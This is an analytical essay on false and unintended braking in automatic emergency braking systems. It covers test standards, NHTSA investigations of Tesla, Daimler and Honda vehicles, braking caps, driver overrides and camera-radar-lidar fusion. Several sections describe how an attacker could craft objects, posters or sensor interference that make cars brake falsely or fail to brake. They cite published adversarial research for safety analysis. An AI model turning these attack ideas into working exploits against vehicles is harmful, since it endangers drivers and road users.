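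Successive frames are also far from independent, because they show nearly the same scene. A reflection may disappear after one frame, but a steel plate or a picture of a person on the back of a van stays in view. If the single-frame error rate is one in 1,000 and one in a hundred of those errors has a lasting cause, waiting for more frames cannot reduce the error rate below one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the one in a billion that the formula gives for three frames.

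An attacker can make an object that keeps causing false detections. Suppose a fake obstacle fools the detector in only half of all frames. A car travelling at 80 km/h and recording ten frames a second takes 27 frames while it covers 60 m. Even if each frame were independent, the chance of the obstacle fooling the detector at least three times in a row would be 88%. An attacker who has extracted the software can also find out how many frames the confirmation step requires and adjust the object until it fools the detector for that long. The object still has to appear in the car's path at a believable distance, which may well be harder for a flat picture than passing the confirmation step.

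Requiring confirmation before braking helps someone who wants the car not to brake. If the car needs to detect an obstacle in three frames in a row, hiding a real obstacle in every third frame is enough to keep the count from reaching three. Flashing lights, which repeatedly lowered detectors' confidence in the tests on emergency vehicles, could have the same effect by accident.

### The ISO 21448 limit on unintended braking

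ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise when a car's systems misjudge a situation without being broken. It includes a worked example of how to decide how rare false braking should be in automatic emergency braking (AEB). *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps.

The hazard is unintended braking, because a car behind may run into the back of the one that brakes. The example compares this with what people already do to each other on the road: AEB must not brake unintentionally more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If all vehicles together cover a distance *M* in a year and have *A* rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

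*B* = *M*/*A*.

NHTSA counts nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in the United States in 2019. Americans drove roughly 5 trillion km that year, so *B* is about 2.3 million km. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 45,000 hours of driving, or 1.6 billion decisions at ten a second. A car that made one false action per million decisions would make about 1,600 times as many as this limit allows.

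The comparison is strict in one way, since most unintended braking does not end in a collision. But Betschinske and colleagues point out that it is also generous, because AEB cannot prevent every rear-end collision that humans cause. A maker can correct for the collisions AEB cannot prevent by applying another factor, and can also add a safety margin.

To show that a car meets the limit, the maker drives it and counts. If the true rate is exactly one unintended braking per *B* kilometres, the chance of driving a distance *D* without one is e^(−*D*/*B*). To keep the chance of a lucky pass down to *α*, the test has to cover

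*D* = −ln(*α*) × *B*.

For *α* = 5%, this is about three times *B*, or 6.8 million km on the American figures, without a single unintended braking. If one occurs, the system fails the test. The maker may not keep driving until the average looks better, because repeated chances to pass would let bad systems through.

Few companies want to drive 6.8 million km for every version of their software, so much of the work by Betschinske and colleagues concerns shortcuts. One is to set the limit on harm instead of on braking. If a car is close behind in one in ten cases of unintended braking, and a fifth of those cases end in a collision, then only 2% of unintended brakings cause one. The maker can allow fifty times as many, and the test shrinks to about 136,000 km. (These two fractions are invented, but the standard permits the method.)

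Another shortcut is to count false forecasts of a collision instead of unneeded braking. The prediction software may make many false forecasts for each one that causes the car to brake, so a test can measure their rate over a much shorter distance. The maker then multiplies that rate by the share of false forecasts that lead to braking. Recordings from older cars can supply that share, but only if the new system makes the same kinds of false forecast on them, and the researchers say nobody has yet established how to show this in general.

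The statistics assume that unintended brakings occur independently and at a constant average rate per kilometre. That is reasonable for brakings caused by scattered reflections and shadows, but an attacker who chooses the place breaks both assumptions. If 1,000 cars of one model pass a crafted poster each day and it makes half of them brake, it causes 500 false brakings a day. If those cars each drive 40 km a day and just meet the American limit, together they should have only about one every two months.

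The shortcuts also fail against an attacker. The calculation that made the test fifty times shorter assumed that there is usually no car close behind, but an attacker who wants a collision can wait until a car is there or drive one there. The usual share of false forecasts that lead to braking is also a poor guide when someone has adjusted the object until the car brakes.

More test driving would not solve this. A fleet samples the road roughly at random, but an attacker who has extracted the model can use its gradient to search for inputs that the fleet might not meet in a billion kilometres. A car could legitimately pass the full test and still fail on such inputs, because nobody had put them on the road during the test.

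The target is still worth having because almost all the false braking that drivers experience today is accidental, and a limit based on ordinary driving addresses it directly. But ISO 21448's kilometre count doesn't measure the quantities that are useful for deliberate attacks: how much effort it takes to find a scene that triggers a false action, how many cars the scene affects before someone removes it, and how much harm each false action does.

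### The steel plate and the two parked cars

The US standard, FMVSS 127, instead tests for false braking in two staged scenes. In the first, a car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying flat in its lane. The plate is 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick. Plates like this cover trenches at roadworks and have confused some sensors. In the second, the car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles, one in each neighbouring lane, 4.5 m apart.

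The tests run both with and without the driver braking. In either scene, AEB may add at most 0.25 g of deceleration to whatever the brake pedal produces. That is about 2.5 m/s², less than a third of hard braking, and slows the car by roughly 9 km/h each second.

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, wanted the limit lowered from 0.25 g to zero, because passengers notice a deceleration of 0.25 g and it could confuse or distract the driver. NHTSA kept the limit, saying that very light braking is hard to tell from the effects of wind, tyre friction or engine drag, and that a small extra deceleration is unlikely to cause a crash.

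Several industry groups opposed the false-braking tests altogether. One of them, abbreviated ASC in NHTSA's document, said that Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had no such tests because a maker could program a car to pass any specific one. It added that current sensors no longer have the weaknesses these scenes are meant to expose. Others argued that two scenes are a poor measure of false braking on real roads.

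NHTSA agreed that the tests were "by no means comprehensive". It called them a minimum, meant to stop known faults from returning, and said that being unable to test everything did not justify having no tests. Makers remain responsible for false braking in general, and NHTSA may treat too much of it as a safety defect even if the car passed the tests. NHTSA also considered asking makers to document that they had followed standards such as ISO 21448, or to record AEB events, but put neither in the rule.

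NHTSA's reply justifies having the tests but does not really address the point about programming. One answer could be to vary the test conditions, as NHTSA does in the collision tests, where it chooses the gap between the cars from a range of 12 to 40 m and the front car's braking from a range of 0.3 to 0.5 g. It did not want to publish single values because it had seen systems do well at both ends of a range but inconsistently in the middle. The false-braking tests, by contrast, use one plate size, one approach speed and one gap between the dummy vehicles. Porsche suggested using the scenes in the equivalent United Nations regulation, which include curves and turns. NHTSA agreed that those were relevant but did not add them.

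Passing a scene once is also weak statistical evidence. A tester would need about 300 runs without a false brake to show with 95% confidence that a car brakes falsely at a steel plate less than 1% of the time. A pass is almost no evidence that the car will handle an input crafted by an attacker. The plate and the parked cars resemble things the sensors detect every week, but an attacker looks for something outside the test that the model has never learned to ignore.

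### Doing less at high speed

Makers can avoid much of the uncertainty at high speed by having automatic emergency braking (AEB) brake later, brake more gently, take off only part of the speed, or just warn the driver. The system then misses some chances to avoid a crash, but its false actions are fewer and milder. These limits also reduce what an attacker can make the car do on a motorway, where sudden hard braking does the most damage.

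Earlier rules left makers free to do this. According to NHTSA, the United Nations regulation required a car to completely avoid hitting the vehicle ahead only at closing speeds up to 40 km/h. The voluntary 2016 American commitment also concerned low speeds, although most deaths and injuries happen in faster crashes.

FMVSS 127 narrows that freedom. NHTSA requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) to work for vehicles at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for pedestrians up to 73 km/h. In the tests with a vehicle ahead, the car must avoid contact at up to 80 km/h without help from the driver and at up to 100 km/h with some help. The standard does not prescribe when the brakes come on or how hard. Above 100 km/h, a maker must therefore provide automatic braking but can still decide how much. Between roughly 50 and 80 km/h, the maker does not have that choice, and the car has to start braking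 while the driver could still swerve.

The industry has fought these requirements since NHTSA published them. In *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) recount that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation petitioned the regulator and then went to court in January 2025. The Alliance's president had predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The case has been on hold since February 2025, while the new administration reviews the rule.

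That review led to a November 2026 proposal to move the deadline to September 2031, or to September 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA explains in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that AEB systems on 2025 models struggled in preliminary tests to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

Two years earlier, NHTSA had granted parts of the industry's petitions but refused to relax the no-contact requirement, partly because the technology was improving quickly. It cited tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided the vehicle in every run rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model year. The two findings are compatible, because avoiding a vehicle at 70 km/h in daylight is easier than avoiding one at 80 km/h or avoiding a pedestrian at night. Even so,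 the earlier figures seem to support the original deadline only weakly.

*Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (Chase, 2026) calls the delay unnecessary. Chase, who heads the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. That figure is weak evidence that they can meet the standard, since it includes systems built for the much weaker voluntary commitment. Chase's stronger objection is that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The harm from waiting is also substantial, since NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives a year.

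All the test results that NHTSA cites for the delay are about missed actions. In the proposal, NHTSA asks for comments and performance data on false-positive braking, the safety risks of unexpected braking, and whether the requirements are practicable, within 60 days of publication in the Federal Register. NHTSA has investigated complaints of false braking in cars already on the road, but those cars did not have to meet the new standard. Data from prototypes that do meet it would show how much extra false braking comes with avoiding a crash at 80 km/h, and the makers have such data. Until NHTSA adopts the change, the deadline remains September 2029.

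## Limiting the force of braking and letting the driver override it

A carmaker can't rule out false braking, especially when someone is trying to cause it, but it can limit the harm from each incident. It can program the brake controller to ignore any request beyond a fixed limit on deceleration, braking time, or total speed lost. It can also let the driver cancel the braking.

A cap on braking limits how much speed the car loses, whether the false detection comes from a shadow, a software bug or a crafted input, and whatever the model's confidence. If the controller allows a deceleration of at most 3 m/s² for at most 2 seconds, the car slows by no more than 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

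### The gap a following car loses

The main danger of false braking is that the car behind runs into the one that brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at speed *v*₀ when the one in front slows to *v*₁, and the driver behind copies its braking exactly, but *τ* seconds later. Both cars cover the same distance while braking. The following car also covers *v*₀*τ* metres before it starts to brake, while the front car covers only *v*₁*τ* metres after it has finished. The gap therefore shrinks by

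(*v*₀ − *v*₁) × *τ* = Δ*v* × *τ*,

where Δ*v* is the speed the front car loses.

If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap between the cars shrinks by 9 m when the front car slows by 6 m/s, and by about 42 m when it brakes to a full stop from 100 km/h (27.8 m/s). A car following half a second behind at that speed has a gap of 14 m, so it would have 5 m left after the slowdown but would crash if the front car stopped. At the median gap of 1.74 seconds that Mobileye reported to NHTSA, the following car is 48 m behind and avoids a crash in both cases, though with only about 7 m to spare after a full stop.

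The front car's deceleration does not appear in the formula. As long as the following driver can copy the braking, only the total speed loss matters, so capping that loss gives the strongest guarantee and also limits how bad a crash can be. If the driver behind keeps a steady speed, the cars collide at a relative speed of no more than Δ*v*, which is 22 km/h with the 6 m/s cap.

A cap on deceleration helps when the vehicle behind has weaker brakes. If a car stops from 100 km/h at 8 m/s² and a loaded truck behind it can brake at only 5 m/s², the truck needs 29 m on top of the 42 m.

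An attacker can get around a cap on each braking event by triggering several in a row. Three events that each cut the speed by 6 m/s slow a car from 100 km/h to about 35 km/h. The maker could apply the cap to all the braking within, say, ten seconds, but then an attacker could trigger false braking just before the car reaches a real obstacle, leaving the car with no automatic braking for the obstacle itself.

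### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctions in a car's electronics, gives carmakers a formal reason to prefer weaker actions. It grades each hazard on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is how badly the hazard could hurt people. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability is how likely the driver or other people at risk are to avoid the harm.

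| Scale | Grade 1 | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Light or moderate injuries | 3: injuries that people may not survive |
| Exposure | Very rare situations | 4: more than a tenth of driving time |
| Controllability | At least 99% of people can avoid harm | 3: fewer than 90% can |

Each scale also has a grade 0, for hazards that need no special safety requirements. For other hazards, the standard sets the safety level with a lookup table that gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means the strictest level, ASIL D, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 mean levels C, B and A. At 6 or below, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. The level determines how rigorously the maker has to design and test the parts involved.

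A false full stop on a busy motorway could score 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which makes it level D. If a cap limits the speed loss to 6 m/s, severity and controllability might both fall to 1. The total is then 6, and the hazard drops to QM. (These scores are illustrative, as each maker does its own grading.)

The strict requirement then applies to the cap, because the original hazard returns if the cap fails. This is worthwhile because a simple limiter is much easier to verify than a learned model. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes BMW's approach to safety, gives an example from lane keeping. If the system steered out of the lane with extreme force, a driver could not stop it even with both hands firmly on the wheel, so the hazard gets level D. A limit on steering force prevents this without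 any cameras or object recognition. The system can still drift gently out of the lane, but the driver can correct that, and the hazard usually drops to QM. The maker might then accept one such drift every 1,000 hours, a rate low enough to be safe with an attentive driver and high enough to check by test driving.

Limiting the steering works well for lane keeping because staying in a lane rarely takes extreme steering. Emergency braking often takes full force, so a similar limit would more often keep the car from braking as hard as it needs to. Werling and colleagues also warn that the approach fails for cars that let the driver stop watching the road, because nobody is ready to correct the errors that the limiter lets through.

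The grades are less reliable when someone causes the hazard on purpose. An attacker can choose a moment when another car is close behind, so a low exposure grade means little. The severity and controllability grades are affected less because they depend largely on how hard and how long the car brakes, which the cap limits.

### What a cap costs in a real emergency

A cap on braking force weakens justified braking as much as false braking. A car travelling at 80 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² must start braking at least 31 m from a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. If a cap halves the deceleration, a car that starts braking at 31 m hits the vehicle at 57 km/h. To stop in time, it would have to start braking twice as far away, when it is 2.8 seconds from the vehicle at 80 km/h instead of 1.4, so it would have to decide earlier.

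If the total speed loss from automatic braking is capped at 6 m/s, starting earlier doesn't help. A car travelling at 80 km/h will still hit the vehicle at 58 km/h unless the driver also brakes. That crash is much milder than one at 80 km/h, with about half the energy. FMVSS 127 would rule out such a low cap at this speed because its tests require cars to stop without contact.

Makers can soften the trade-off by designing the system to brake in stages. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to the truck maker Daimler, the regulator NHTSA distinguishes between a warning, partial braking and full braking. A system can brake partially on moderate evidence and fully only on strong evidence, so that most accidental false braking is mild. This protects much less against someone who has a copy of the model, because they can keep adjusting an input offline until it triggers full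 braking.

### Mobileye's proposal for earlier, gentler braking

Gentle braking can prevent a crash if it starts early enough. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) propose Automatic Preventive Braking, a system based on this principle. All three worked at Mobileye, which stood to gain if carmakers adopted the idea.

They object that AEB ignores what would happen if the car in front suddenly braked. With a threshold of 2 seconds to collision, AEB would let a car follow 3 cm behind another at 36 km/h if the gap was closing at only 1 cm per second. Their system instead calculates the gap the car would need to stop safely if the one in front braked hard. When the actual gap falls below that, the car starts to brake, but with limited *jerk*, the rate at which deceleration builds up.

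If a car at steady speed brakes with constant jerk *j*, its deceleration after *t* seconds is *jt*, and it has lost

½ × *j* × *t*²

of its speed. With a jerk of 2 m/s³, chosen here for illustration, the car loses 1 m/s in the first second. Immediate full braking would take off 8 m/s. If the false detection disappears after a second, the driver behind may hardly notice.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this allows a better balance between false braking and missed obstacles. Makers tune AEB for extremely few false actions because sudden hard braking is frightening and dangerous, so it misses more real obstacles. If false braking were milder, makers could tolerate more of it, miss fewer obstacles and let the system work at high speed. This fits the rule for when to brake, because the car needs less certainty when a false action does less harm.

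They estimate that the system would eliminate roughly 99% of front-to-rear crashes. For existing AEB with collision warning, they cite a 64% reduction in front-to-rear crashes with injuries. The two figures are not really comparable, because the 64% comes from an IIHS study of real crashes, while they did not measure the 99% on the road. Their estimate also assumes that equipment faults and missed detections cause the system to fail in fewer than one in 100 dangerous situations.

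If braking builds up gradually, the system also has to act on a much earlier forecast. Stopping from 100 km/h takes about 98 m if deceleration increases at 2 m/s³ to a maximum of 8 m/s², compared with 48 m if the car brakes fully at once. To stop before a stationary obstacle, the car would have to start braking about 1.8 seconds sooner.

Limiting jerk does not limit the total speed loss. In the proposal, the car keeps braking until it stops, the gap is safe again or the driver switches the system off. A fake obstacle that stays in view can therefore still stop the car, and a following driver who copies the braking still loses 42 m. The gentler start makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to fool the car for longer, and it gives both drivers more time to react. But a maker who wanted a firm guarantee would also have to cap the speed loss.

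### Tesla slowdowns and Daimler trucks

Two American investigations give some idea of what false braking does on real roads. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year inquiry into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) began a more detailed stage of an inquiry into Daimler's Freightliner and Western Star trucks.

| | Tesla cars, model years 2021–2022 | Daimler trucks, model years 2017–2022 |
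|---|---|---|
| System that braked | Cruise control, including Autopilot | AEB |
| Vehicles covered | 695,000 | About 250,000 |
| Reports, without duplicates | About 25,900 | 347 |
| Typical speed loss | 10–20 mph (16–32 km/h) in 1–3 seconds | About 5 mph (8 km/h), according to Daimler |
| Reports of a crash | None | 24 |
| Reports of injury or death | None | 13 of injury, one of a death |

In the Tesla events, cars slowed unexpectedly while cruise control or Autopilot was on, but this was not emergency braking. It often happened on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. If a car suddenly loses 10 to 20 mph, a following car gets 7 to 13 m closer during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Most following drivers have that much room at motorway speeds, so it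 is unsurprising that NHTSA found no collisions.

NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard", but stressed that it had not concluded that no defect exists. The problem had also become rare. Tesla released two software updates aimed at it in early 2022, and NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the closure.

Daimler's typical event looks milder than Tesla's, since losing 5 mph shortens the gap to a following vehicle by only about 3 m. Yet about one report in 14 involves a crash. The crashes may come from a small number of much longer brakings. Transport Topics' *NHTSA to Evaluate AEB System Errors on Certain Cascadias* quotes the regulator's account of early complaints, which ranged from a brief touch of the brakes to a complete stop in the travel lane. If the longer brakings do cause most of the crashes, a cap on total speed loss would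 prevent many of them and leave the typical event unchanged. NHTSA has asked Daimler for the speed at the start and end of each recorded braking, which should help settle the question.

The two cases do not show that stronger braking caused the trucks' crashes. Trucks differ from cars in weight, brakes and how they use the road, and the systems that braked had different purposes. The number of reports also depends on who complains and when. NHTSA noted that complaints about the Teslas coincided with a recall, the opening of its inquiry and press coverage.

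Daimler offered four AEB systems for its trucks, three of them versions of its own Detroit Assurance. NHTSA found that those three were failing at similar rates, while trucks of the same models and years with the fourth, Wabco's OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims. The choice of AEB system therefore seems to matter a great deal, though the comparison doesn't show which feature makes the difference. According to Carscoops, a Freightliner also braked hard for a steel trench plate in an NHTSA test, and Daimler replied that the test did not represent real driving.

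The truck case was still open in late May 2026, when NHTSA (2026) gave Daimler until 13 July to answer some of its questions. In one of them, NHTSA asks for Daimler's assessment of the alleged defect, including its causes and the risk it poses.

Cars with false AEB activations have crashed too. NHTSA opened inquiry EA25002 into about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, according to its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). It had 475 reports, three alleging a crash. Honda suggested some customers may not have understood the system's limits, while many customers said dealers could not reproduce the problem or had called it normal. The case was still pending, with no recall, according to a December 2025 copy of *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* on CarComplaints. An earlier inquiry into the Honda CR-V and Accord involved 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents, according to NHTSA's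 *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024).

### Whether the driver can override in time

An attacker cannot disable the override with a crafted input, because it doesn't depend on the model. But the driver first has to notice the braking, decide that it is wrong and move a foot. The table shows how much speed the car has lost by then, for a driver who takes 1.5 seconds and for one who takes 2.5. The last column applies the gap formula to the quicker-reacting driver, assuming the driver behind also reacts after 1.5 seconds.

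| Braking | Speed lost after 1.5 s | Speed lost after 2.5 s | Gap lost if the driver overrides after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, at 8 m/s² | 43 km/h | 72 km/h | 18 m |
| Capped at 2.5 m/s² | 13.5 km/h | 22.5 km/h | 5.6 m |
| Jerk limited to 2 m/s³ | 8 km/h | 22.5 km/h | 3.4 m |

With full braking, even the faster driver overrides too late to protect a car half a second behind at 100 km/h, because the gap is only 14 m. In town the override is almost useless, because a car braking fully from 40 km/h stops in 1.4 seconds. With weaker braking, the driver can cancel it while most of the gap remains, so an override works best with a cap on braking force or a gentle start. The Tesla drivers could correct slowdowns of 1 to 3 seconds partly because those slowdowns were usually weaker than a full emergency stop.

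The controls can also delay the driver's override. NHTSA asked Daimler how far a driver has to press the pedal to override the braking, and whether they must first release the accelerator completely. That requirement would delay a driver who already has a foot on the accelerator. But if a light touch is enough, a startled driver could cancel justified braking by accident. A driver who is looking at a phone when the car brakes also doesn't know whether the obstacle is real, and distracted drivers are the people AEB is meant to protect.

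Carmakers told NHTSA that automatic braking at high speed could prevent drivers from steering around a crash, which they said could be safer. The regulator answered that swerving works only if there is another lane with enough space and the driver can handle the car at that speed. It was not persuaded that swerving is safer or that braking prevents it. FMVSS 127 does not specify what AEB must do when the driver steers, so each carmaker decides whether turning the wheel cancels the braking.

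Drivers can also switch off AEB in advance in many existing cars. MEMA, a suppliers' association, told the US regulator, NHTSA, that this helps when the same object or structure predictably triggers false braking. The US standard bans a switch whose only function is to turn AEB off, except in police vehicles. NHTSA reasoned that such a switch would reduce the safety benefit, and that makers should fix false braking instead. This makes sense for ordinary faults, since many drivers with a switch would leave AEB off. But if someone put up a poster designed to trigger braking beside a commuter's usual road, the commuter would have no dedicated switch and might have to override the braking every day until someone removed the poster or the maker updated the software.

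## Redundant sensors and what they do under attack

A second sensor can keep a car from braking for nothing, whereas a cap or an override limits the harm once braking has started. A poster that fools a camera may have no effect on a radar, which measures reflected radio waves, so a carmaker that fits both can require them to agree before the car brakes. This helps less if something can mislead both sensors at once. Requiring agreement also gives an attacker a new way to stop the car from braking when it should.

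### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light arriving from each direction. A learned model can use the picture to tell a van from a bridge, but it has to estimate how far away the van is, for instance from its size in the image. Darkness, glare and fog make the picture worse.

A radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance. If the gap is closing at speed *v*, the echo also comes back at a higher frequency, shifted by

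2*vf*/*c*,

where *f* is the transmitted frequency and *c* the speed of light. For a typical car radar at 77 GHz, closing at 100 km/h shifts the echo by about 14 kHz, so the radar measures closing speed directly. Radar works in the dark and in fog, but it returns only a few, coarsely located points per object, which makes it poor at identifying what the object is.

Lidar, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars, measures how long laser pulses take to bounce back. A pulse that returns after time *t* has hit something at distance *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so a reflection from 40 m away arrives after about 267 billionths of a second. Many pulses produce a cloud of points that shows an object's shape precisely but not its colour. AEB in ordinary cars mostly relies on a camera, a radar or both, while driverless taxis such as Waymo's also carry lidar.

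Because the sensors work differently, an attack on one often doesn't affect the others. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that a sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it can fool a camera while barely affecting the lidar.

### Early, middle and late fusion

Combining the measurements is called *sensor fusion*. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies fusion systems by how far each sensor's data has been processed before the software combines it.

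In early fusion, the software combines raw measurements or simple features and processes them together. It might project each lidar point onto the camera image and attach to the point whatever the image shows there. This requires knowing exactly how the two sensors sit relative to each other.

In middle fusion, a separate network extracts features from each sensor's data, and the software then merges the two sets. Training determines how much each sensor counts.

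Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately and combines the nearly finished results. A simple version compares the box that the camera model draws around an object with the box from the lidar model. If their overlap is a large enough fraction of the total area they cover, the software treats the two boxes as one object.

Early and middle fusion can use evidence too faint for either sensor to report alone, so they may be more accurate. Late fusion with fixed rules is easier to debug, and Cao and colleagues note that engineers can write safety rules directly into it. Unlike the other designs, it also produces a separate result from each sensor, so a designer can count the results like votes.

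### Voting with two or three sensors

Suppose each of two sensors reports an obstacle that isn't there in one decision out of 1,000, and misses a real one in 2% of decisions. These rates are illustrative and apply before the car checks several frames for confirmation.

If both sensors must agree, a false action requires both to be wrong at the same moment. With independent errors, this happens with probability 0.001², or one in a million. But now a miss by either sensor stops the car from braking, and the chance of that is

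1 − (1 − 0.02)² = 3.96%.

If instead either sensor alone can trigger the action, the miss rate falls to 0.02², or 0.04%, and the false-action rate roughly doubles to one in 500.

With a third sensor of the same quality, the maker can require any two of the three to agree. If each sensor is wrong with probability *e*, at least two are wrong with probability

3*e*² − 2*e*³.

This comes to one false action in about 330,000 decisions and a miss rate of 0.12%, so both errors are much rarer than with a single sensor.

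All of this assumes the sensors fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Fog scatters the light that both a camera and a lidar depend on, and a knock to the car can shift both out of alignment. Sensors can also share a power supply or a clock. Training can introduce a common cause too. Zhou, Wu and colleagues explain that developers use lidar measurements as the correct answers when they train camera-radar models to estimate distance, so a systematic lidar error could end up in a car that has no lidar.

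Reliability engineers often describe this with a share *β*, the fraction of each sensor's errors that come from a cause affecting all of them. If *f* is the false-action rate of one sensor, the rate when both must agree is approximately

*βf* + ((1 − *β*) × *f*)².

With *β* = 0.1, this is 0.0001 plus less than a millionth, or about one in ten thousand. The false-action rate is now a hundred times higher, even though nine out of ten errors are still independent. At ten decisions a second, the car would make a false decision about every 17 minutes instead of every 28 hours.

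| Rule | False actions, independent errors | Missed actions, independent errors | False actions, *β* = 0.1 | Missed actions, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| Both must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.96% | 1 in 9,900 | 3.76% |
| Either suffices | 1 in 500 | 0.04% | 1 in 530 | 0.23% |
| Two out of three | 1 in 330,000 | 0.12% | 1 in 9,800 | 0.30% |

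A third sensor doesn't reduce shared errors, so two-out-of-three voting has almost the same false-action rate as two sensors that must agree. The third sensor is still worth having because the voting system misses far fewer obstacles. For the one-in-a-million figure to be even roughly right, *β* would have to be about as small as *f*, so no more than about one error in 1,000 could have a shared cause. A maker would need a very large amount of driving data to show that.

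### One fooled sensor

An attacker changes these numbers by choosing which sensor fails and when. The next table covers the case where the attacker fully controls one sensor and the others keep their ordinary, independent error rates.

| Rule | Chance of a false action when the attacker wants one | Chance of a missed action when the attacker wants one |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 0.1% | 100% |
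| Either suffices | 100% | 2% |
| Two out of three | 0.2% | 3.96% |

If both sensors must agree before the system brakes, fooling one is enough to suppress braking but almost useless for provoking it. If either sensor can trigger braking alone, fooling one provokes braking but rarely suppresses it. The maker therefore has to decide which attack to worry about more. More attackers would profit from false braking, which favours requiring agreement. But hiding something from a camera can be as easy as switching on a flashing light at night, so requiring agreement also makes the system easy to disable.

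Two-out-of-three voting helps prevent both false alarms and missed obstacles when an attacker fools one sensor. If the attacker makes one sensor report an obstacle that isn't there, the car brakes only if another sensor mistakenly reports one too. If the attacker blinds one sensor, the other two must both detect the obstacle, so the miss rate is the same as for two sensors that must agree.

The protection that redundant sensors provide depends on how many of them one attack can reach. If a car takes a majority vote among two front cameras and a radar, a poster that fools both cameras can decide the result. Some devices, such as an automated insulin system with a single glucose sensor, have no second sensor to compare against.

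### Five camera-radar models under attack

Many research models learn how to combine their sensors, so engineers can't look up a voting rule. Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested how five of these models behave when one sensor supplies bad data. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate distance. DORN uses late fusion, and the other four use middle fusion or something close to it. The team left out early-fusion models because the ones it found were not open source.

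The researchers took driving recordings from nuScenes, a public dataset, and altered either the camera images or the radar points, never both. Of the eight camera attacks, three were ordinary blurs, like those from a dirty lens. Four imitated motion blur, which earlier work had shown that sound aimed at a camera's stabiliser can cause. The last imitated an extra lens placed in front of the camera. The three radar attacks gave points the wrong distance, added false points or removed real ones.

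The table gives average precision for object detection (higher is better) and average error for distance estimation (lower is better). "Worst" is the worst result under any attack on that sensor.

| Model | Measure | Camera attacks: before → worst | Radar attacks: before → worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Precision | 0.363 → 0.270 | 0.380 → 0.365 |
| CRN | Precision | 0.473 → 0.353 | 0.575 → 0.530 |
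| RC-PDA | Distance error | 0.83 → 2.85 | 0.88 → 1.07 |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | 2.04 → 10.79 | 2.04 → 2.31 |
| DORN | Distance error | 2.38 → 10.80 | 2.26 → 2.64 |

Most models' scores before attack differ between the two sets of tests, so only the changes are comparable. Attacks on the camera cut detection precision by about a quarter and made distance errors three to five times larger. Attacks on the radar had much less effect, even when they removed 70% of the points or tripled some distances. Adding 10% false radar points slightly improved the precision of both detectors, which suggests the radar had little influence on them.

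The camera attacks may have harmed detection more than the precision scores indicate. Under most of them, RADIANT's precision levelled off at about 0.27 and CRN's at about 0.35, and stronger blurring hardly lowered either score further. The team altered only the front camera's images, but the nuScenes cars have six cameras. The models may have missed nearly everything in front of the car, the area that matters for emergency braking, and kept their remaining score by detecting objects to the sides and behind.

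Zhou, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between the sensors to how the models use them. The detectors usually take their list of possible objects from the camera and keep only the radar points that fit an object on the list. They therefore discard false radar echoes that match nothing in the image, but also correct echoes from cars that the camera has missed. Cars using these detectors would resist an attacker who targets the radar to make them brake, but would offer little resistance to one who targets the camera to stop them from braking.

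The simulated, black-box attacks degraded the data in general and did not use the models' gradients to find the most damaging change. The small effect of the radar attacks is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker who has extracted the model could do. Such an attacker could search for the few false points that the software would accept and put them all in the car's lane. The five programs are also research models, and a production AEB system may give radar much more weight.

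### Attacks on several sensors at once

Researchers have paid little attention to whether sensor fusion stops attacks. Of the 48 studies that Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed, seven attacked fusion systems and 15 included real-world tests. The reviewers cite only four that made coordinated attacks on several sensors. They also found that papers on single-sensor attacks often recommended fusion as a defence without testing whether it would have helped.

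Cao and colleagues tried to make an object that neither a camera nor a lidar would detect. They assumed a white-box attacker, who might buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its software. Since paint and stickers do not work on lidar, the team changed the object's shape, which affects both sensors.

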